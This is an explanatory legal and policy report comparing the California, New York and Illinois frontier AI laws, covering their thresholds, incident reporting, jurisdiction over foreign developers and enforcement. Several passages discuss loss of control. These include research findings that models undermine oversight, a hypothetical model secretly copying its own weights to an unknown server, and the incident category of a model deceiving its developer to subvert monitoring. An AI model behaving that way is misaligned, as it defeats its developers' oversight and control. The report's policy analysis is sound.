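# The limits of US state regulation of frontier AI: global development, jurisdiction and loss of control

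## What do the state frontier AI laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The laws require the companies that develop these models to publish their own plans for preventing catastrophes, describe each new model when they release it, and report certain serious incidents to a state agency. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on January 1, 2027, though two of the Illinois duties start a year later.

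All three laws mention loss of control, the possibility that a developer or user can no longer govern what a model does, but none defines the term.

### Frontier models and their developers

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad set of data and can do many kinds of work, from writing software to summarizing contracts. The three state laws treat a foundation model as a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 computing operations, the basic additions and multiplications a chip performs. The count includes the first training run and any training the developer adds later, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

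Only a few companies build such models because performing 10^26 operations takes so much hardware. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 8,000 years to do it. To finish in three months, a developer needs roughly 32,000 such chips, along with the buildings, electricity and engineers to keep them running.

Computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too. It therefore ordered the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, the first time by January 1, 2027. The department can recommend changes, but the Legislature has to enact them.

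A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, well before any release. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had a combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties in the three laws apply to large frontier developers.

### What researchers mean by loss of control

Researchers disagree about how much the term "loss of control" should cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 by a group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses it narrowly, for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. A system would need several capabilities to cause such a scenario, such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. The danger grows if the system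 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers intended.

Experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. Computer Weekly reported that the Bengio group judged that AI systems could not yet cause them and that the evidence did not show when or how they might. The group also found that models had become better at planning and at undermining oversight since the previous edition of its report, in January 2025, which made them harder to evaluate.

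Other researchers define loss of control more broadly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date"; on the widest reading, a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails counts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets out a scale with three levels: "deviation", with minor consequences that are easy to interrupt; "bounded" loss of control, with severe consequences that people can still interrupt; and "strict" loss of control, with severe consequences that are hard to stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) keeps the Bengio group's definition because catastrophic cases call for a different and more urgent response. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), part of the problem is that writers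 on the subject often never define what it means to be in control.

Loss of control can be passive or active. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because their competitors have done the same. In active loss of control, a system behaves in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats both as loss of control and cites evidence that today's systems already use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios.

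A legislature that wants to attach a legal duty to loss of control has to choose a point on this range. The three state legislatures did so indirectly, by leaving the term undefined and attaching their duties to the harm that follows. As a result, most episodes of a model acting outside its developer's control have no legal consequences in themselves.

### From a vetoed bill to three statutes

California first tried to regulate frontier AI with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes the bill as a stricter version of SB 53, the law that followed. Among other things, SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. After the veto, a group of experts called the Joint California Policy Working Group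 on AI Frontier Models prepared the California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature credited the working group with "sound principles for policy" and argued for disclosure. It observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail for the public and the government to rely on. It reasoned that mandatory reports, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents would supply the missing evidence. The Legislature wrote that collective safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

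Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York eventually followed it, but the RAISE Act that its legislature first passed in June 2025 was a different kind of law. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), that bill would have required large developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and barred them from deploying a model that created such a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating a chapter amendment, a second bill that revises the one just signed. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

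The amendment replaced the entire original article and removed its ban on deploying a model with unreasonable risk. The text that the New York State Senate (2026) took up as S. 8828 follows SB 53 so closely that its findings repeat California's hopes for AI in "wildfire forecasting and prevention". California's findings name loss of control among the catastrophic risks that concern it, but New York's version of the same sentence mentions catastrophic risks only in general.

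Some legal commentary still in circulation describes the first version of the RAISE Act, not the one that takes effect in January 2027. For example, Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* refers to "large developers" and their safety protocols, which appear to be the terms of the 2025 text. The later version uses the terms "large frontier developers" and "frontier AI frameworks".

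Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The Daily Herald reported that legislators had modeled it on the California and New York laws, and quoted Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling". The enacted law kept the operative sections of the earlier engrossed bill unchanged, so commentary on that version still applies.

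### The duties compared

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This is accurate for their thresholds and definitions, but the laws differ in deadlines, audits, whistleblower rules and penalties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
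| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers write, publish and follow one, and review it yearly | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | At or before release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
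| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the state office accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies and the state agency accepts |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
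| Report of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement and fee | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
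| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer must describe how it handles ten matters. Four concern risk assessment: the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards chosen in light of the assessments, the use of outside parties to test the risks and safeguards, and a review of all this before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. Four concern the company itself: its internal governance, its response to incidents, its adoption of industry and international standards, and the security of its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and could be stolen. The developer must also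 describe how it revises the framework. The item most relevant to loss of control is how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The California and New York frameworks differ in one point of wording, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten matters, while California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" them. A New York regulator could use this wording to reject a vague framework, though none has yet had occasion to do so.

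The three laws require a large developer to follow the framework it has published, and each state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. None of the laws prevents the new version from being weaker.

The transparency report is shorter and covers a single model. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the document developers usually publish with a new model, meets this requirement if it contains the same information. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety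 or national security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

Some of the most relevant material is not public. Developers send the state agency confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and all three laws exempt both these summaries and incident reports from public-records requests.

Davis Wright Tremaine singles out the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules as the Illinois duties that begin in January 2027. But the act applies its later start date only to the framework and the audit, so transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk also begin in 2027. For a year, large developers in Illinois will have to summarize assessments made under a framework the state does not yet require. This will matter little to most of them, because California already requires one.

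California and Illinois protect whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the authorities, or a responsible colleague, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or about a violation of the state's act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter. California goes further in court, where once an employee has shown that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

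The civil penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers. All three states also require frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue to report critical safety incidents, but none of the three penalty sections provides for a fine if they don't.

### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

Nearly every duty depends on the phrase "catastrophic risk", which the three laws define in the same words. The definition covers only a "foreseeable and material risk", which excludes dangers that are remote or that nobody could have anticipated. The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk during training, or while its weights are stored on a server from which someone might steal them.

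It is enough that the model will "materially contribute" to the harm, even if it is not the sole cause. The harm counts only if over 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if property losses exceed $1 billion. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

All of this harm must arise from "a single incident". If a model's errors injured five people in each of twenty unconnected accidents, the hundred injuries would fall outside the definition.

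During that incident, the model has to do one of three things: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or evade the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step would seem to fall outside the second clause, because a human is overseeing the model.

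The definition excludes information a model provides if the public can already find it elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Although the 
words "evading the control" look broad, the laws cover an AI system's escape only if it creates a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Suppose that a model copies its own weights to a server that its developer does not know about, and then does nothing. The copying is plainly an evasion of control, but it falls under the definition only if it creates that risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and might well conclude that it does, since a capable model at large could do great damage.

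The state laws hardly cover passive loss of control, in which companies and governments gradually hand their decisions to AI systems. In that case no system has evaded anyone's control, and the harm may not result from any single incident.

There are reasons to set the threshold this high. Some researchers would count a chatbot's lapse as loss of control, and requiring companies to report every such lapse would overwhelm the agencies. The California Legislature also wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. But as a result, the laws take little account of small failures of control, even those that might be early signs of larger ones.

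### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer has to report an event to the state only if it is a critical safety incident. The three laws recognize four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
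4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An incident involving stolen weights or loss of control becomes reportable if it injures even one person, a far lower threshold than the 50 casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk. Property damage does not count under either heading, however costly. It is reportable only as a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which requires more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a model escaped its developer's control and deleted a hospital's billing records, the developer would not have to report it unless someone was physically harmed or the deception clause applied.

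Deception is the only ground on which a developer may have to report before anyone has been harmed. The model must deceive its own developer, not just a customer or an outside company, and behavior that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count. The episode must also demonstrate an increase in catastrophic risk, which is defined by thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Two safety teams acting in good faith could disagree about whether the same logs show such an increase.

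The reporting deadline also depends on what the developer knows. In California, the 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for a long internal inquiry. Members of the public can also file reports, but the agencies are required to review only those from developers.

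California's whistleblower chapter has its own, slightly wider definition, which covers foundation models of any size and includes unauthorized access to weights that leads to property damage. An employee may therefore be protected for reporting an event that the company has no duty to report.

### No license, no approval and no state safety standard

None of the three laws requires a license to build a frontier model, and no state official has to approve a model before release. A developer may publish the transparency report on the same day it puts the model on sale.

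The requirement closest to a license is the disclosure statement in New York and Illinois. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, even in part, unless it has filed a current statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. But the contents listed in the laws are the company's name and addresses, its principal owners and people for the state to contact. Neither law requires a finding that the company's models are safe before it can file. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

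None of the states sets a level of risk that a model may not exceed. A large developer has to describe how it sets thresholds and how it assesses its models against them, and then has to do what it described, but it chooses the tests and the passing marks itself. Digital Policy Alert lists the Illinois act as including a "testing requirement", which is true only in this limited sense. If a company set its thresholds so high that no model it was likely to build would reach them, published that framework, followed it and made no misleading statements about it, it would be hard to say which provision it had broken. The Illinois audit only checks compliance with the act's own requirements, so it would not impose a limit on risk either.

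The first version of the RAISE Act did set a standard: it would have banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide much of what "unreasonable" meant, but the attorney general could have enforced the ban against a company that faithfully followed a poor framework.

The current laws enforce the commitments that developers set for themselves. Before these laws, a company could publish a safety framework and abandon it without legal consequence. All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. New York may add further requirements, because its amended act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules and consider additional reporting and publication requirements, including for information about what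 happened after an incident.

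## Which developers and models can a state law reach?

A state can hold a developer to its law only if the statute covers the developer and its model, a court has jurisdiction over the company, and the state can collect if it wins. Developers often meet some of these conditions but not others. A Chinese company might release a model that New York's law covers, yet have so little connection to New York that no court there could hear the case. A French company with an office in Palo Alto might be easy to sue in California but fall outside the state's law because it trained its models with too little computing power.

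### Where the model has to be

The amended RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York, under the scope clause of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). This test concerns the model, so the location of a company's headquarters does not alone decide whether the Act applies, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so a developer meets the test if it sells New Yorkers access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Almost every commercial frontier model would meet this test.

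The clause matters more for models that a developer keeps to itself. Suppose a company trains a frontier model in Texas and lets only its San Francisco staff use it for the six months before release. Nobody is developing, deploying or operating the model in New York during that time, so the company would not have to give New York a summary of the risks from using it internally. If one engineer in the company's Manhattan office starts using the model, the model is arguably operating in part in New York. No court has interpreted the clause yet.

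Section 18 of the Illinois act, which requires the disclosure statement, has nearly the same wording. Section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency report and the audit, has no territorial limit. California's act has no territorial clause, according to the full text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

State courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature showed that it intended otherwise. Morrison Foerster infers from California's silence that SB 53 "may have extraterritorial application", which is possible, but under this presumption silence usually counts against it. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to overtime that nonresidents had worked in other states, even though their employer was a California company.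 New York's highest court applied the same presumption in *Global Reinsurance v. Equitas* (2012) and declined to extend the state's antitrust law to an alleged conspiracy in the London insurance market. In Illinois, *Avery v. State Farm* (2005) limited the consumer fraud act to transactions that occur "primarily and substantially" in the state.

The presumption hardly affects how California's law applies to a laboratory in San Francisco, because its managers write the framework and decide on releases in California, even if the chips are in Texas. For a developer abroad, a court would have to decide where a failure to publish a framework takes place. The attorney general could argue that it takes place where California residents use the model without the required information. The developer would answer that it made every relevant decision in another country. A failure to report an incident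 is easier to locate, because the report is due at an office in California.

The Illinois audit requirement is the hardest case because Section 10 doesn't specify its territorial reach. A court could read that omission as a choice to cover developers everywhere, or as a sign that the legislature never meant to override the presumption against extraterritorial reach. The state has one strong argument for the broader reading, based on the law's purpose. None of the best-known frontier developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so a law that governed only conduct inside the state would have almost nobody to audit.

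### Who falls outside the definitions

Only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and New York and Illinois define a person as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organization. A US national laboratory or a foreign defense ministry could therefore train a model of any size without having to report to either state. It is less clear whether the definitions cover state-owned companies. Both list companies and corporations but end with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that everything on the list must be nongovernmental.

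California's chapter on frontier models does not define the word "person", and California courts are reluctant to read that word as including public bodies. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's false claims law. The chapter does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a public research consortium.

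Businesses that only use, host or build on a model that someone else developed are not frontier developers either, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Fine-tuning is less clear because a model's computing total includes later training, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model might itself count as a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that fine-tunes another company's model, adding a thousandth of the total computing power, doesn't seem to fit that definition.

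The revenue threshold leaves out a different group, startups that could train a frontier model before selling anything. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the training would take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in April 2025 with no product on sale.

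If a company like this trained a frontier model and never released it, state laws would not require it to produce a framework, a summary of internal risk or a transparency report. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but it would not be fined for failing to do so. This gap matters for laws that mention loss of control, because a developer can lose control of an unreleased model too.

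California's legislators deliberately narrowed SB 53. Amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which called the bill a "very light-touch approach." The amendments also removed the attorney general's proposed power to adjust the definitions.

The threshold also lags behind a company's growth because it is based on revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company that had no revenue in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 2028. The laws do count revenue from any country and any line of business, including the revenue of affiliates. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A large investor with a minority stake might not count as an affiliate, since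 none of the laws defines "control".

### A fixed threshold and falling costs

The compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations until a legislature changes it, while the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold will miss new models that are as powerful as today's but take less computing to train. The think tank says efficiency doubles every 16 months. OpenAI researchers measured the same rate in 2020, but in image-recognition systems.

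Estimated progress is faster for language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is close to a threefold improvement each year. A sixfold yearly improvement is slightly beyond the fast end of the range.

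To see what each rate implies, take a model that needs exactly 10^26 operations today. The computing needed to match it later is the original number divided by the yearly improvement, once for each year:

| Improvement in training efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Threefold each year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
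| Sixfold each year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If the computing needed to match the model falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could match it in two years with about 3,600 chips running for three months, instead of 32,000. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the developer would need about 900. In either case, the new model would fall outside all three laws, although it could do whatever the covered model can do. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the same rates may not hold for abilities such as long-term planning or evading oversight.

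Developers can also make a capable model with little computing power by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final definition leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Even a large frontier developer, which must report incidents involving its frontier models, has no duty to report those involving a distilled model below the threshold. California and Illinois only encourage such reports.

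Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts, however, that more models could cross the threshold as computing improves and investment continues, which would bring more developers under the law. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and that the number crossing each year will increase.

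Even as more models pass a law's computing threshold, the law still misses capable models trained with less computing. By 2028, a well-funded company could have to publish transparency reports on a dozen unremarkable models because it trained them with a great deal of computing, while a more efficient competitor could match the best of them without having to publish any.

A threshold could instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much computing as the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer would need to know how much computing its competitors had used, which they rarely disclose.

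This matters in California because the state must consider, when it reviews the law's definitions, whether developers can tell before they start training that the law will cover them. The California Department of Technology lists this criterion on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page and invited public comments until June 1, 2026. Another criterion is whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered. At present they usually can't, because many developers don't publish their training compute. In practice, developers therefore make the first decision about whether they are covered, and the National Law Review advises them to write a coverage memorandum recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York.

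### Jurisdiction over an online business

To fine a company, a court needs personal jurisdiction, which is the power to bind that defendant. A company can always be sued at home, normally where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Elsewhere, the Fourteenth Amendment requires purposeful availment, which means the company must have deliberately sought business or some other benefit in the state. The claim must also arise from or relate to those contacts, and it must be fair to make the company defend itself there.

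A company can do business with Americans without satisfying this test in every state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker injured his hand in a machine made by an English company, which sold its products in the United States through an independent distributor. The US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction because the company had targeted the US market as a whole but not New Jersey specifically. A foreign AI developer that reaches American customers only through a large cloud provider could make a similar argument.

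*Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) made it harder for online sellers to argue that California courts lack jurisdiction over them. A Californian who bought clothes from a website on his phone alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, had installed tracking software on it and used his data without consent. Shopify argued that it treated Californians like everyone else. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against Shopify by ten votes to one. The court held that a company that knowingly takes data from Californians' devices for profit has aimed its conduct at California, even if it does the same in every other state.

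An AI developer that signs up Californian customers, bills them and continually answers their requests would struggle to argue that its contacts with California are accidental. However, *Briskin* was a privacy case, and it does not bind state courts, where an attorney general would probably bring a suit for penalties. California and Illinois let their courts exercise jurisdiction as far as the Constitution allows. New York's statute is narrower, but it covers a company that transacts business in the state or contracts to supply services there.

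A state could also ask companies to consent in advance to being sued in its courts. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which an out-of-state company that registers to do business agrees to answer any lawsuit in the state's courts. Robert Mallory could therefore sue the railroad in Pennsylvania, even though he lived in Virginia and had worked for it in Ohio and Virginia. The vote was five to four, and Justice Samuel Alito, in the majority, suggested that such laws might violate the dormant Commerce Clause.

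Neither the New York act nor the Illinois act treats filing a disclosure statement as consent to jurisdiction, though both could have. New York's highest court held in *Aybar v. Aybar* (2021) that, under existing state law, registering to do business isn't consent to general jurisdiction either. Illinois adopted a consent rule in 2025, but only for certain lawsuits over toxic substances. Either legislature could make foreign developers easier to sue by adding a sentence on consent to its disclosure requirement, but it would risk the constitutional challenge that Alito described.

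A federal frontier AI law could reach some foreign developers that no single state can. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment, which governs federal courts, does not impose the same limits on jurisdiction as the Fourteenth, which governs state courts.

### Collecting from a company abroad

If a company ignores a state's lawsuit, a court with jurisdiction can enter a default judgment, but the state must then find property to seize in order to get any money. This is easy when the company has offices or bank accounts in the state. If the company has no office there but sells to local businesses, the state may be able to collect the money those customers owe the company.

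Collecting from property in another state is less certain. States must generally enforce one another's court judgments, but an old exception covers penalties. In *City of Oakland v. Desert Outdoor Advertising* (2011), the Nevada Supreme Court refused to enforce a California judgment that penalized a company over a billboard, because the judgment's purpose was to punish. The frontier AI laws provide for civil penalties payable to the state, so a developer with assets only in Nevada could raise the same objection.

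Courts in other countries are even less likely to enforce a state's penalty. They often enforce foreign judgments in commercial disputes, but common-law courts have long refused to collect another government's fines, and no treaty with the United States obliges Chinese courts to recognize a US judgment. A New York penalty of $3 million against a company with no property or customers in the United States would probably go unpaid.

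The disclosure requirement gives New York slightly more leverage. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among them and reports that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, although a spokesperson declined to say how. The daily fine for failing to file adds up to $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of one percent of revenue for any company large enough to owe it. The fine is also poorly defined, because it applies to a person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither New York nor Illinois defines.

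The published list of registered developers may have more effect than the fine. A bank or hospital in New York could check it before buying access to a model, and might prefer a listed supplier. A state can also refuse to use a foreign company's products, which does not require jurisdiction over the company. In February 2025, Governor Hochul banned the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from state government devices, but the ban does not apply to private users.

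### A Californian, a French and a Chinese developer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is headquartered in San Francisco. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for SB 53, so it evidently considers itself covered. It said its revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $5 billion by August 2025, well above the law's revenue threshold.

California's courts have jurisdiction over Anthropic for any claim, and the company has plenty of property in the state. New York could base jurisdiction on Anthropic's office and customers there. Illinois could base it on sales to its residents, at least for the disclosure statement. Anthropic's best argument against Illinois would concern the audit, since the company writes and carries out its framework in California. For a developer like Anthropic, the main limits on state power are the Constitution and the contents of the laws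 themselves.

Mistral AI, based in Paris, sells access to its models through an API and publishes the weights of many of them. Its chief executive told the Financial Times in February 2026 that annualized revenue had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Its 2025 revenue must have been well under $500 million, but that may not hold for 2026.

The compute threshold is the larger obstacle to coverage. Mistral said that it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At 400 trillion operations per second each, those chips would need more than two and a half years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Unless the run lasted that long or the chips ran much faster, the model is not a frontier model under the state laws, and they impose no duties on Mistral for it.

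This may change, because in June 2025 Mistral announced a data center with 18,000 newer chips, which could pass the threshold in about five months at the same speed. If Mistral trained a frontier model there and sold it to New Yorkers, New York's law would cover the model from its release. A court would probably find jurisdiction if Mistral had contracted with those customers directly. If Mistral had sold only through a cloud provider, it could cite *Nicastro* to contest jurisdiction. California would establish jurisdiction more easily, because Mistral has opened an office in Palo Alto. Either state could try to collect a penalty from money that American customers owed Mistral, so the company would have to weigh the penalty against the value of its American business.

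DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, publishes its model weights for anyone to download. Its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 contains enough detail to estimate the training compute. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token (a fragment of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

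The result would be similar for Alibaba, a much richer company. It had revenue of more than $130 billion in its fiscal year to March 2025, but by the same rule its largest open-weight Qwen3 model, released in April 2025, took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Both companies have since released models that may have used more training compute.

Suppose DeepSeek's next open-weight model did pass 10^26 operations. If a company in New York downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, the model would be operating in New York, and the state's law would cover it. But jurisdiction over DeepSeek depends on what DeepSeek itself did, and another company's download doesn't count as DeepSeek's contact with the state. New York could point to DeepSeek's app and API, if New Yorkers used the same model through them. It might also argue that DeepSeek had published the weights on Hugging Face,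 which has its headquarters in New York City, though using a local company's website is weak grounds for jurisdiction. Even if a court accepted one of these arguments, the state would have few or no DeepSeek assets to seize.

The American company that downloaded the weights would be much easier to sue, since it has an office, a bank account and customers in the state. But New York's law imposes no duties on it, because it did not train the model and so is not a frontier developer.

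## Can courts or the federal government set state AI laws aside?

A developer under a state's jurisdiction may still argue that the state had no right to pass its law. A court could strike the law down under the US Constitution, or Congress could override it with a federal statute (preemption). The president cannot repeal a state law, but his administration has used lawsuits, grant money and pressure on legislators to discourage states from regulating AI. As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted the three frontier AI laws, and there were no public reports of a court ruling on any of them.

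### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not unduly burden interstate commerce even when Congress has not legislated, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts apply it mainly against protectionism, and they almost always strike down laws that favor local businesses over out-of-state competitors.

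The frontier AI laws don't favor in-state companies over out-of-state competitors. California's law burdens companies based in California most. The Illinois law mostly burdens companies from elsewhere, but that alone does not make it protectionist, and Illinois has no well-known frontier developer to protect. In a similar case, *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the US Supreme Court let Maryland ban oil refiners from running gas stations, although every affected refiner came from another state, because Maryland had no refiners of its own to protect.

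A state law that treats local and outside companies alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. The Supreme Court set this test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Bruce Church grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them 31 miles away in California. Arizona ordered the company to pack them in Arizona so that the boxes would carry the state's name. This would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000, and the Court held that Arizona's interest in the reputation of its melons did not justify that cost.

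In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut beer-pricing law, reasoning that a state may not directly control commerce that takes place wholly outside its borders. The law made brewers affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in the three neighboring states, so a brewer could not freely cut its price in Massachusetts. The Court also instructed judges to consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws.

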